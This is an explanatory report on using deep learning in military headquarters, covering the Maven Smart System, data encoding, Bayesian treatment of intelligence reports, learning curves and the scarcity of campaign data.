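# Deep learning in high-level military decision-making: data requirements, computational cost and vulnerability to deception

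## Deep learning and the layers of a military decision system

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Armed forces use it to find vehicles in drone video and satellite images, to merge reports from different sensors and, since large language models arrived, to draft plans and answer staff officers' questions in ordinary English. Headquarters used decision-support software long before they adopted deep learning, and much of it followed rules written by hand. Deep learning differs from those programs and from older kinds of machine learning in the form and amount of data it uses, the computing it needs, which is usually greater, and the ways an enemy can fool it. There is disagreement about how large these differences are and how much of a commander's work can rely on a deep model despite them.

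### How the models work

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training fits the weights to data, and inference runs the fitted function on new input. Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre (2022), in *Military Applications of Machine Learning*, sort the methods by what they learn from: supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answer, unsupervised learning finds groupings in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning uses trial and error.

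A detector that marks vehicles in aerial images usually learns from a large set of pictures in which people have drawn a box around every vehicle, a method called supervised learning. The network receives each picture as a list of numbers, about six million for one colour frame of high-definition video. Each layer takes the numbers *x* from the layer before it, forms weighted sums and sets negative results to zero. In symbols, *h* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights and *b* a set of constants. The last layer gives a score, such as 0.3 for "vehicle" at a spot where the human label says there is one. A loss function *L* measures the error, and the training program shifts every weight *w* a small step in the direction that reduces it, replacing *w* with *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. After many steps, the early layers typically respond to edges and textures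 and the later ones to wheels, barrels and outlines. The network learns these features from the labelled pictures, without people specifying them.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, while the world keeps changing. Distribution shift is the difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco (2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*) that they noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and had to go back to its developers to improve it.

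Boosted trees, one of the strongest classical methods, learn from tables. To predict which supply convoys will arrive late, an analyst prepares a table with a row for each past convoy and a column for each fact that might matter, such as distance, road surface or number of trucks. The program builds a small decision tree ("is the distance over 80 km?"), then a second tree to predict the first one's errors, and continues for hundreds of trees, adding up their outputs. This works well when each column means the same thing in every row. Boosted trees work poorly on raw images because the same vehicle appears in different pixels whenever the camera moves, so a column of pixel values has no consistent meaning.

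A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and signs with probabilities attached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, and believes that the enemy would bring bridging equipment forward in 80 per cent of cases before an attack and in 20 per cent of cases otherwise. If the equipment moves forward, Bayes' rule raises the chance of attack to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent. Experts can estimate these probabilities where no data exist, and anyone who doubts the result can see which estimate to dispute. They cannot single out a number to dispute in a deep network, because its answer depends on millions or billions of weights at once.

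Weapon systems could engage targets automatically decades before deep learning. *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that expert systems in the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). These expert systems were rule-based and did not learn from data.

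Large language models are also deep networks. They are trained on huge bodies of text to predict what comes next, and can then do many tasks without separate training for each. They have extended deep learning from images to the written work of a headquarters.

### From sensor to order

The table divides the work between sensing and command into five layers. US Air Force colonel John Boyd described a similar process as a loop of four steps (observe, orient, decide, act). Five layers are more useful here because each takes a different kind of input. The examples are invented.

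| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | In a battalion | In a theatre headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Images, radar returns, intercepted signals | Labelled detections | A drone camera picks up one vehicle | Satellites photograph the rail yards of a region |
| Fusion | Detections and reports from several sources | One estimate of what is where | One track on a local map | A map of all known enemy formations |
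| Assessment | The fused picture, intelligence, background knowledge | A judgement of what the enemy is doing and may do next | The vehicle belongs to a platoon guarding a bridge | The enemy is moving reserves south |
| Planning | The assessment, the commander's aims, the forces at hand | Courses of action | Which gun can reach the vehicle, and how soon | How to share out tomorrow's aircraft |
| Decision | Courses of action and their risks | An order | Fire, wait, or leave it alone | Shift the main effort of the campaign |

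Soldiers also distinguish three levels of command. The tactical level covers single engagements, the operational level covers the campaign that joins them together, and the strategic level covers the choice of national aims and of the force to commit to them. A headquarters at any level works in all the layers. A lieutenant who orders a shot works in the decision layer, and an analyst who counts tanks in a satellite picture for a four-star general works in the sensing layer. Here, "high-level" refers to the layers of assessment, planning and decision, where someone has already interpreted the inputs and the outputs commit forces. The work in these layers gets harder at higher levels of command, because the situations are rarer and the results take longer to appear.

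The American military's Maven Smart System illustrates these layers in the way it handles a single enemy vehicle. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the process using the Pentagon's public demonstrations and documents from Palantir, which builds the software. A computer-vision model finds the vehicle in live drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around it on the operator's screen. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. The detection then joins a map that also shows data from other sources. In 2024, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding 179 sources into its copy. If the vehicle becomes a target, the software ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The operator picks one, the chain of command approves,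 the order goes out, and the same screen shows the result.

A second path leads up to people who may never see the image. The vehicle becomes one of forty in a count for the district. Someone compares the count with last week's and with reports of fuel trucks, then writes in the morning briefing that enemy armour is gathering east of the river and could attack within two days. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can now do part of this work, taking in thousands of detections to find patterns over time. The briefing sentence reduces six million numbers per frame to about fifteen words. An analyst can check a box around a vehicle against the image in seconds, but a commander who doubts "could attack within two days" has no check that simple, and nothing in the sentence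 would show if the vehicle was a dummy.

At the operational level, the planning layer can be a large system in itself. American air planners work on a 72-hour cycle, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco analyse stage by stage. Commanders issue guidance in the first 12 hours. The staff then spends about a day choosing and ranking targets, and 30 hours, partly overlapping, matching them to weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers. Writing the order takes another six hours, and it goes out 12 hours before the flying day begins. The two analysts see the most room for software in building the target lists, allocating aircraft and drafting the order. They liken allocating aircraft to the scheduling that parcel companies do, which is a task for optimisation algorithms and does not require deep learning. They think matching weapons to targets still needs the judgement of the people who plan the missions,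 and they leave the guidance stage to a separate study.

### What a decision-support system does

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning it gathers information and offers assessments or options to a human who decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a decision-support system as one that performs all six of the functions they list.

It *ingests* data of every kind, from sensor reports and weather to chat messages and briefing slides, and keeps them in one continuously updated store. It *generates* information to suit the user. A tactical air defender gets a list of threatening aircraft and of units that could intercept them. A logistics planner gets a list of units likely to run short of ammunition. A combatant commander (the head of one of the top American regional or functional headquarters) gets a note of unusual enemy behaviour, with an estimate of the risk and suggestions for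 deterring that behaviour. It *enables* users to build their own displays and rearrange their workflow. It *automates* the steps that follow a decision, such as sending a fire order to an artillery unit after a human has approved it, or drafting a situation report. It *shares* the store with other headquarters and allies, filtered by classification and release rules. It *interfaces* with older systems, so users don't have to retype coordinates from one screen into another.

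Deep learning is used mainly in the first two functions, where it analyzes images and text and proposes interpretations. The other four run largely on ordinary software, though language models are beginning to write the summaries and reports. Some of the controls are simple rules. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads artificial intelligence for NATO's version of Maven, gave an example in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. If a nation supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, a tag in the file keeps it out of the targeting screens. If a deep network has found a vehicle in that image, the tag also restricts where the finding can go.

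This mixture matters when people credit "AI" with the system's results. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said in March 2026 that before such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Much of the improvement could come from putting the data in one place, whatever kind of model then processes it.

### How widely armed forces use such systems

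Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use software to review drone video, when there was far more footage than analysts could view. The 18th Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, in a test that went rather poorly, but by 2022 had made it central to its targeting. The system had about 20,000 users in 2025 and licences at every combatant command by early 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives later figures from James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense: about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, with the war against Iran in between. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the covered commands. The Marine Corps message describes the platform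 as joining strategic, operational and tactical data. The user counts do not separate people who use the system to plan or assess from those who only look at a map.

Maven is the best documented case, but Ukraine has Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with systems at the tactical and strategic levels.

NATO bought its own version in March 2025. According to NATO (2026), the system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026 and was accredited for the alliance's classified network. Some accounts put the milestone in August, probably because one of the alliance's centres posted the news on 12 August. According to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, the press release from NATO's military headquarters came out on 30 June. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published at the end of November, mentions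 only an "initial" capability, which does not fit NATO's statement. The system had more than 10,000 users by mid-2026, and some 550 people worked with it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the programme, told Forces News that the generals and admirals are convinced, and that the resistance comes from officers of his own rank who prefer to keep using PowerPoint slides.

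The most often quoted figure is that 20 soldiers with Maven do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco, who wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The corps achieved this in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which build up from simulation to live fire at practice targets, whereas the earlier cell was working in a war. Probasco relied on interviews and on watching one exercise, and left out the details of how the system performs because it was in operational use. The comparison is good evidence that a small team can now move quickly from detection to fire order, but weak evidence about whether the team's choices were as sound, and it cannot separate the effect of deep learning from that of shared data and digital forms. Army leaders want to reach a thousand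 good targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision if the work were divided evenly.

### The case for keeping deep models low

The argument against this expansion has three premises. A deep network needs many examples, but high-level decisions are few, unlike one another and badly recorded. It also needs computing power that a field headquarters may not have. An opponent who studies the network can cause it to make errors. The conclusion is that deep learning belongs in the low layers, where sensors supply plenty of data, and that even there its output should pass through other controls, such as written rules, classical models and human review, before any force acts on it.

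Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. That August, in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) advised armed forces to keep machine learning out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence roles for the near future and perhaps longer. Eckersley gave four reasons, none of which concerned the cost of computing: adversaries can fool the models, they can hack the computers that run them, systems built by reinforcement learning behave unpredictably, and automated systems on opposing sides could react to each other and accidentally start or widen a war. Eckersley recommended using machine learning for logistics, maintenance and cyber defence instead.

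Eckersley also drew the line in a different place from the argument above, based on whether an enemy can influence the input. Battlefield image recognition fails that test, as does advice to generals, because a camera pointed at enemy territory is the part of the system that the enemy can influence most easily. Allowing deep learning in the sensing layer but not the planning layer therefore requires another reason, such as that errors in sensing are easier to catch.

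In *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018), who wrote from inside British defence research and industry, included all three premises in their list of unsolved problems: new theatres of war with very little training data, opponents who set out to deceive the system, and field computers with few resources on jammed and crowded radio links. They added that combat decisions carry "high regret" if they go wrong, so users must be able to trust and interpret any advice. They wanted research on the hard problems and early use where data already existed, as in logistics, and did not conclude that AI should stay in the low layers. They thought that in many areas the shortage of labelled data and skilled people limited progress more than computing did.

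Both papers discussed machine learning or AI broadly, and in 2018 they could not have covered the use of language models in headquarters. If a type of decision has occurred only five times, five examples are too few for a boosted tree as well. The shortage therefore counts against deep learning in particular only if some other method copes better with it, as a Bayesian network built on expert judgement might. Language models have already learned from a vast amount of text, including military history and doctrine, but the papers leave open whether that can substitute for examples of the decisions themselves.

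## The form in which data must arrive

Models need numerical input, but a headquarters works mostly with messages, slides, maps and conversation. Galán and colleagues sort data into structured (tables in a database), semi-structured (a fixed layout, but no table) and unstructured (prose, images, video). For years, the type of data largely determined which methods a staff could use. It matters less now because language models can take prose directly, but converting a report into numbers can still lose information that a commander needs.

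### One report in four encodings

Suppose that a liaison officer sends a headquarters this report from a villager, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit type | Bridging company |
| Place | Sawmill on the east bank, to within 500 metres |
| Time seen | 05:40 |
| Direction of travel | (blank) |
| Rating | F2 |
| Free text | "Six or seven long trucks under nets. My brother-in-law saw them, I did not." |

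The rating follows a NATO scale for human sources, which *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) describes in detail. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) grades the source, and a number from 1 (confirmed by other independent sources) to 5 (improbable) grades the content. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for judging the source or the content, respectively. An F2 report therefore comes from an unknown source, and its content, which the scale labels "probably true", is unconfirmed but fits the other information.

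To use the report in a boosted tree, an analyst has to turn it into one row of a table. The unit type becomes a 1 in a column headed "bridging" and a 0 in the columns for other types. The place becomes a distance to the river, and the time becomes hours since the sighting. If the analyst codes the rating letters A to F as 1 to 6, "cannot be judged" lands next to "unreliable", and a split such as "source rating above 4" sends unknown sources and unreliable ones down the same branch. It is better to leave the cell empty when the source cannot be judged. Most boosted-tree programs accept empty cells and learn during training which branch such rows should take, though this can mislead if the reasons for the gaps change later. The details about the brother-in-law and the 500-metre margin are lost unless somebody added columns for second-hand reports and margins of error before training began.

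The rating column may also hold less information than it seems to. Icard describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of 695 ratings that American intelligence officers gave in field exercises. Three quarters of the ratings were B2, and a column with so many identical entries gives a tree little to split on. Although doctrine requires officers to judge source and content separately, 87 per cent of the ratings paired matching grades (A with 1, B with 2 and so on). The officers' content grades differed from the instructor's answer about half the time. Habits may have changed since then.

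A Bayesian network can represent doubt about a report if the staff can agree on a number for it. In the earlier example, a sighting of bridging equipment, treated as certain, raised the chance of attack from 10 to 31 per cent. This sighting is only "probably true". Icard cites one study in which 90 per cent of officers agreed that "probably" meant 0.75, and another in which their readings of "probable" ranged from 0.10 to 0.99.

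Even if everyone accepts 0.75, there are two ways to enter it. Jeffrey's rule takes 0.75 as the officer's final belief that the equipment is there. It averages the chance of attack with the equipment forward (31 per cent) and without it (2.7 per cent), giving 0.75 × 0.308 + 0.25 × 0.027, or about 24 per cent. Pearl's method takes 0.75 as the strength of the report alone and combines it with what the network already holds. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) gives the general formula, which in this case is

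P(attack | report) = Σₓ λₓ P(attack, *x*) / Σₓ λₓ P(*x*)

Here *x* is either "equipment forward" or "equipment not forward", and λₓ is the likelihood of such a report in each case. With λ at 0.75 and 0.25, the answer is 0.065 / 0.38, or about 17 per cent.

The gap can be much wider, as in a medical example from *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018), where 80 per cent certainty about a test result gives a 12 per cent chance of disease by Jeffrey's rule and 3 per cent by Pearl's. Jacobs suggests Jeffrey's rule for correcting a belief and Pearl's for adding evidence to it, but admits that this guidance is vague. The F2 rating fits neither well. The 2 means that the officer has already compared the message with other information, so if the network also holds that information, Pearl's method counts it twice. Jeffrey's rule avoids the double counting, but its result depends entirely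 on the officer's number. If "probable" can mean anything from 0.10 to 0.99, the chance of attack can be anything from about 6 to 30 per cent.

A Bayesian network can also record which source each report came from. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, gives the credibility of each source its own variable, shared by all the reports from that source, so a new report can change how much the earlier ones count. This works only if analysts know which reports share a source. If a second villager repeats the brother-in-law's story and the staff enter it as independent, Pearl's method raises the probability of attack from 17 to 24 per cent without any new evidence. Treating an unidentified source as a separate one is, in the paper's words, "possibly a dubious assumption".

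Blank fields do little harm here, because the calculation sums over every value the missing entry could have. New units are harder to handle. In *Network Fragments*, a paper from the 1990s, Laskey and Mahoney (2013) describe an analyst who receives a report of a missile battery's radar, with an ellipse on the map showing where it may be. An earlier image shows an unidentified unit inside the ellipse, and an earlier radar report came from somewhere else. The analyst has to consider whether these are one battery, one that moved, or one that nobody has seen before. A network with a fixed list of variables has no place for a new battery, so Laskey and Mahoney store small pieces of network and assemble them for each situation. *Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks* (2013) shows the assembly for a similar report. The program enters the reported unit, place and time as evidence, then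 copies in the relevant pieces of network.

An image network usually needs an array of fixed size. If the brother-in-law had taken a photograph, software might shrink it to 640 by 640 pixels with three colour values each, or about 1.2 million numbers. A truck 60 pixels long in a picture 4,000 pixels wide would shrink to about 10 pixels, and the array would not include the time and place stored in the file. Without a photograph, a developer can plot the report on a grid. A square area 64 kilometres wide, cut into 500-metre cells, gives 128 by 128 cells. With one layer for each of 20 unit types, that makes 327,680 numbers, all zero except a 1 at the sawmill.

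Those zeros are ambiguous, because a cell that a patrol searched and found empty looks the same as a cell nobody has visited, unless the developer adds a layer marking the searched cells. The developer can express doubt about a company's location by putting 0.25 in each of four neighbouring cells, but four doubtful reports of four different companies would produce the same pattern. The time and the rating can go into further layers, but the free text has no natural place in them.

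For a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. The model uses that number, *t*, to look up a row in a table *E*. The row, *x* = *E*[*t*], is a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers called the token's embedding. Training adjusts the numbers in *E* along with the model's other weights, and tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar rows, so "truck" lies closer to "tank" than to "Tuesday". Later layers mix each token's vector with those of other tokens, in proportions that the model computes from the vectors. After a few layers, "bridging" in "bridging company" has a different vector from "bridging" in "bridging loan".

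The whole sighting report comes to fewer than a hundred tokens and still mentions the brother-in-law, but only in words. Nobody has set how much weight "I did not" should carry against "bridging company", and a one-line summary may omit "I did not". Unless software writes "direction unknown", the blank direction field may leave no trace, and the model may fill in a plausible direction. Grid references break into chunks of digits, so developers do better to calculate distances with a mapping program.

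### Why pixels and tables suit different methods

Shuffling the columns of a convoy table in the same way for every row leaves it as useful as before, but shuffling the pixels of a photograph makes it unrecognizable. In pictures and text, much of the meaning lies in which items are near each other, and deep networks exploit this. A convolutional network, the classic kind for images, slides one small grid of weights over the whole picture, so what it learns about wheels in one corner applies everywhere else.

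Cells in a table have no neighbours in this sense. A distance in kilometres may sit beside a yes or no for "escorted" and a code for the road surface, and many cells may be empty. Each split in a decision tree tests one column, so the scale of the other columns doesn't matter, and training mostly passes over useless columns. A neural network adds up weighted inputs from all the columns, so someone first has to rescale the columns, fill the gaps and turn categories into numbers, and each of these choices can change the result. This is why boosted trees remained the usual choice for mixed, sparse tables, such as supply and maintenance records, long after neural networks had become standard for images. Their advantage has since shrunk, and deep networks pretrained on many artificial tables now compete with trees on small tables.

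### What language models changed

Earlier models could use a sighting report only after someone had designed columns for its contents. A language model can take the report as written, along with related slides and emails. The model usually doesn't need to be retrained to use these documents, because separate software retrieves them. That software splits every document in a store into passages and computes a single embedding for each passage. It then computes an embedding for the user's question, selects the passages whose embeddings are most similar to it, and places them before the question in the model's input.

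Format matters much less in this arrangement, and other requirements matter more. The software can fetch only the documents it has permission to open. Those documents need labels. Yesterday's target list and today's have nearly the same text, and therefore nearly the same embedding, so only a reliable date shows which one is in force. The answer also needs a link to its source passage, so that an officer who reads "bridging company at the sawmill" can find out that the villager did not see it. The software can also retrieve text that an enemy has planted in a document.

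Some data must still arrive in a fixed format. The scheduling algorithm that assigns aircraft to targets can't read slides and needs rows and columns. A language model can fill these in, but it has to convert "six or seven" to either 6 or 7, so a checker needs to see the original wording next to the number.

### Ammunition and aircraft

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worked through two planning tasks, the resupply of ammunition to Army artillery and the 72-hour air tasking cycle, to find the main obstacle to decision-support systems. They concluded that in both tasks the software would be manageable and access to data would be the main difficulty.

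To resupply the guns, a staff forecasts what they will fire, collects a status report from every unit, draws up an order and plans the deliveries. The status reports cover stocks, consumption and expected needs for the next one to three days, and have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Much of the coordination happens by phone, email and chat. Maven already holds the target lists that software could use to forecast demand. The software would also need data on the stocks at every unit and depot, the available trucks and drivers, and the state of the roads.

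In the air tasking cycle, staffs have mostly built the target list in Excel and PowerPoint. A shared drive could let everyone edit one copy, but classification rules and poor communications often force headquarters to keep separate copies. If one headquarters moves a target to the no-strike list and another still uses an old copy, aircraft may bomb civilians or friendly troops.

Later in the cycle, planners need details that only a squadron has. Suppose striking a target requires four long-range missiles of a type that only certain pilots are qualified to fire. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two each, and two pilots are free. Unless the pilots' qualifications are in the system, someone has to ask the squadron whether those two are qualified.

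The missing data are therefore about the planners' own side. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the American military has become much better over two decades at sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units, but has made little progress in sharing data on stocks, drivers, spare parts and pilots. Units keep that information in spreadsheets and slides and often regard it as local paperwork.

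This only weakly supports the case against deep learning in particular, because a scheduling algorithm without a neural network would fail on the same missing pilot record. A language model might help by reading the squadron's spreadsheet as it is. However, nobody has built either of the two systems, and the judgement that the software would be manageable rests largely on what companies such as FedEx and UPS already do in places where they are not under attack.

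The two analysts blame the problem mainly on bureaucracy, because units worry that outsiders will misread their data or find mistakes in it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to keep catalogues of their data and the ways to access it, "across all classification levels". Twenty years earlier, a Pentagon review had called for common data standards and better sharing, so the order may not solve the problem.

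### Security boundaries

Other officials described the same problem in 2026. The Army opened a data operations centre in April to help units with data management, and its director, Colonel Reginald Evans, said that an access problem showed up "on really day one". Harper (2026) reports in *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year* that the centre takes requests from anyone whose data sit "behind another security boundary". Evans's deputy, Chad Nash, said that problems that took perhaps two months to solve at the beginning now take days.

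Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, considers adoption the toughest challenge. In GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, he explains this as running AI "in the right enclave", meaning a suitably secure network, and giving it access to the material it needs. A model must be cleared for the classification level of the documents it handles. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the version of ChatGPT the Pentagon approved in August is for unclassified work, so a staff officer cannot use it on a secret slide.

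Some of these barriers are deliberate. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, a dissertation by a former Finnish naval officer, points out that many military systems have no connection to the internet, which protects them from attack but makes it much harder to collect their data for training. Armed forces may not want one big dataset, since a spy who stole all of it would learn more than one who stole a fragment. Vasankari also notes that information is lost before any encoding, because armies tend to use data once, for the task at hand. If they store the result, they often don't keep the raw recording or the operator's reasons, so nobody can later check why an analyst wrote "bridging company".

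In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed incorrect classification for "trapping vital data in stovepipes" and ordered a small trial of AI tools to help classify information. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, quotes Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, who agreed that over-classification is a problem. Wallin warned that AI could also make mistakes faster, and that an adversary can piece together a secret from individually harmless items. An adversary could do the same with the shared data store that a decision-support system needs. One squadron's list of qualified pilots reveals little, but all such lists, combined with data on missile stocks and fuel, would show an enemy what the air force cannot do next week.

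### What standards settle

Armed forces have long had standards for messages. The air tasking order follows the United States Message Text Format, which is rigid enough for software to read the order and reliably distinguish, for example, a radio frequency from a time. The special instructions issued with the order are often in prose, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think language models could be useful for writing them.

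Map symbols also have standards, APP-6 in NATO and MIL-STD-2525 in the United States. A symbol's frame shows whether the unit is friendly or hostile, the picture inside shows its type, and the fields around it give details such as the time and the source rating. Each symbol also has a code, which can be used directly as a column in the data for a decision tree or as a layer of the input to an image network.

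With such standards, every headquarters would draw the bridging company the same way and find 05:40 and F2 in the same place. They would still not know whether the trucks had left by noon, or whether another officer would have given the report a 3. The rating scale is already a NATO standard, and a common scale did not stop the officers in the 1968 study from giving most reports the same grade. Standards also do not move data across a security boundary, so the planner would still have to phone for the pilots' qualifications even if they were in perfect order on the squadron's computer.

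## How many examples are needed, and whether wars supply them

Even a complete, clean dataset of past campaigns, available to everyone who needed it, would contain very few examples. How much this limits a model depends on how quickly its error falls as examples are added, and that rate varies enormously from task to task.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows a model's error on new cases against the number of examples in its training data. Across a wide middle range, the curve is usually close to a power law:

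ε(*m*) = α · *m*^β + γ

Here *m* is the number of examples, α depends on the task and the model, and γ is the error that remains no matter how much data is added. The exponent β is negative, and the more negative it is, the faster the error falls as *m* grows. Halving the part of the error above γ takes 2^(−1/β) times as many examples. As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector trained on 10,000 labelled vehicles misses 20 per cent of vehicles, and γ is zero. If β is −0.35, the developers need about 72,000 labelled vehicles to cut the miss rate to 10 per cent, and about 525,000 to cut it to 5 per cent.

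Most theoretical work predicts an exponent of −0.5 or −1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested this at the Chinese company Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, using about 50 years of processor time. They trained networks on subsets of their data, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best network size at each step. Error followed a power law in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, but the exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35.

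| Exponent | Where it comes from | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Theory, steeper prediction | 2 times as many |
| −0.5 | Theory, shallower prediction | 4 times as many |
| −0.35 | Steepest end of the measured range | About 7 times as many |
| −0.128 | Translation from German to English | About 225 times as many |
| −0.07 | Shallowest end of the measured range | About 20,000 times as many |

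Better network designs lowered the error at every training set size but did not make the curve steeper. The power law failed when the networks had so few examples that they did little better than guessing.

Other studies have found steeper curves. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports an exponent of about −0.62 between 900 and 9,000 pictures, so tripling the number of pictures roughly halves the error. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites exponents of −0.3 and −0.7 and warns that the power law appears only if developers retune the model at each dataset size. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) found a much flatter curve for satellite images, with an exponent of −0.03 between 5,000 and 1 million images. At that rate, 200 times as many images remove about 15 per cent of the reducible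 loss. The fit uses only three dataset sizes and measures loss during pretraining, when a network learns general features of images, so it does not show how many tanks a finished detector would miss.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives one reason why curves can be so shallow. Suppose a model masters each kind of situation from one example. If there are *K* equally common kinds, the chance that the next case is of an unfamiliar kind falls exponentially with the number of examples, *m*, roughly as e^(−*m*/*K*). But if a few kinds are common and very many are rare, with the *k*-th most common kind occurring in proportion to *k*^−(1+*b*), the chance falls only as a power of *m*, with an exponent of −*b*/(1+*b*). When *b* is 0.5, the exponent is −1/3, close to the steepest that Hestness and colleagues measured. A drone over a front line films ordinary trucks every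 day but a bridge-laying tank perhaps twice a year, so most new footage only adds more examples of trucks.

### Trees and deep networks on tables

The common claim that deep learning needs more data than classical methods had good support for tabular data until recently. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found that boosted trees and related methods still beat deep networks on typical medium-sized tables of around 10,000 rows.

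Pretrained table models have since reversed that result. To train one, a program generates millions of artificial tables, each by drawing a random diagram of causes and effects and running random numbers through it, and has the network predict one column of each table from the others. The finished network takes the labelled rows of a real table as part of its input, much as a language model takes a prompt, and fills in the missing column for new rows without changing its weights. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the version of TabPFN published in *Nature* in 2025 was trained on about 100 million artificial tables. On real tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it took 2.8 seconds to beat combinations of other methods that had been tuned for four hours.

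The ranking of methods changed quickly on TabArena, a public benchmark whose 51 tables run from 748 to 150,000 rows, according to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). At the benchmark's launch, *TabArena* (2025) described boosted trees as "still strong contenders", with ordinary deep networks equal to them if given enough computing time and pretrained models ahead on the smaller tables. In the October 2026 ratings, given in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the pretrained model Kumo-Tabular had 1,957 points, TabPFN-3.5 had 1,859, and the best boosted trees, a tuned combination of LightGBM models, had 1,411. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a lead of 546 means that Kumo-Tabular should beat the trees on about 96 tables in 100. The differences in error are smaller than that win rate suggests. On average, the best method for each table had an error 17 per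 cent below the trees' and 4 per cent below Kumo-Tabular's.

Table size is also less of an obstacle than it was. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists a limit of 1,000 rows for the first version of the model and a million for the current one. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the previous version already led every rival by 100 points on the 15 TabArena tables with 10,000 to 100,000 rows. Pretrained models have done worse above 100,000 rows, but by September 2026 deep learning led there too, since the strongest competitors were tuned neural networks trained on the table itself. Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, employs some of the people who run the benchmark, but this probably matters little for the main result because a rival's model is in first place.

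An army with a few thousand rows of repair records therefore no longer needs to avoid deep learning for lack of data. Poor records may still be a problem, because Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables in which the signal is too weak to learn, and they warn that this may make their model worse on noisy real data. The results also do not extend to data as scarce as records of campaigns. *Beyond IID* (2026), which tests models on 142 harder tables, leaves out any table with fewer than 100 training rows.

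### What cameras, workshops and campaigns supply

A drone camera at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour. Most are nearly identical and someone has to label them, but an army that can pay for labelling can have millions of images. A fleet of 1,000 trucks that each need three repairs a year yields 3,000 records annually, well within the range of table sizes in TabArena. Modern armies fight only a handful of major campaigns against each other in a generation. Popular uprisings are more frequent, but *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) puts their number at "hundreds at most". The paper adds that the supply of sensor data is also uneven, because an enemy works hardest to hide its rarest and most valuable equipment.

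A campaign does contain thousands of engagements, and a developer might count each as an example. But engagements in one campaign share the same commanders, weather, equipment and enemy, so their results tend to move together. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, then *n* engagements carry about as much information about the average result as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 engagements and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about ten. With 10,000 engagements it is still about ten. For a question about the campaign as a whole, such as whether the opening surprise was worth the risk, there is only one outcome.

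The overlap can also make a model look better than it is. If a tester shuffles all the engagements and sets aside a random fifth, the test data will include the same brigades and the same valley as the training data. A proper test holds back a whole campaign. *Beyond IID* reports the effect of random shuffling on two tables in which the rows belong to groups. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation with the proper ranking of only 0.49 in one case and 0.60 in the other, where 1 would mean the same order.

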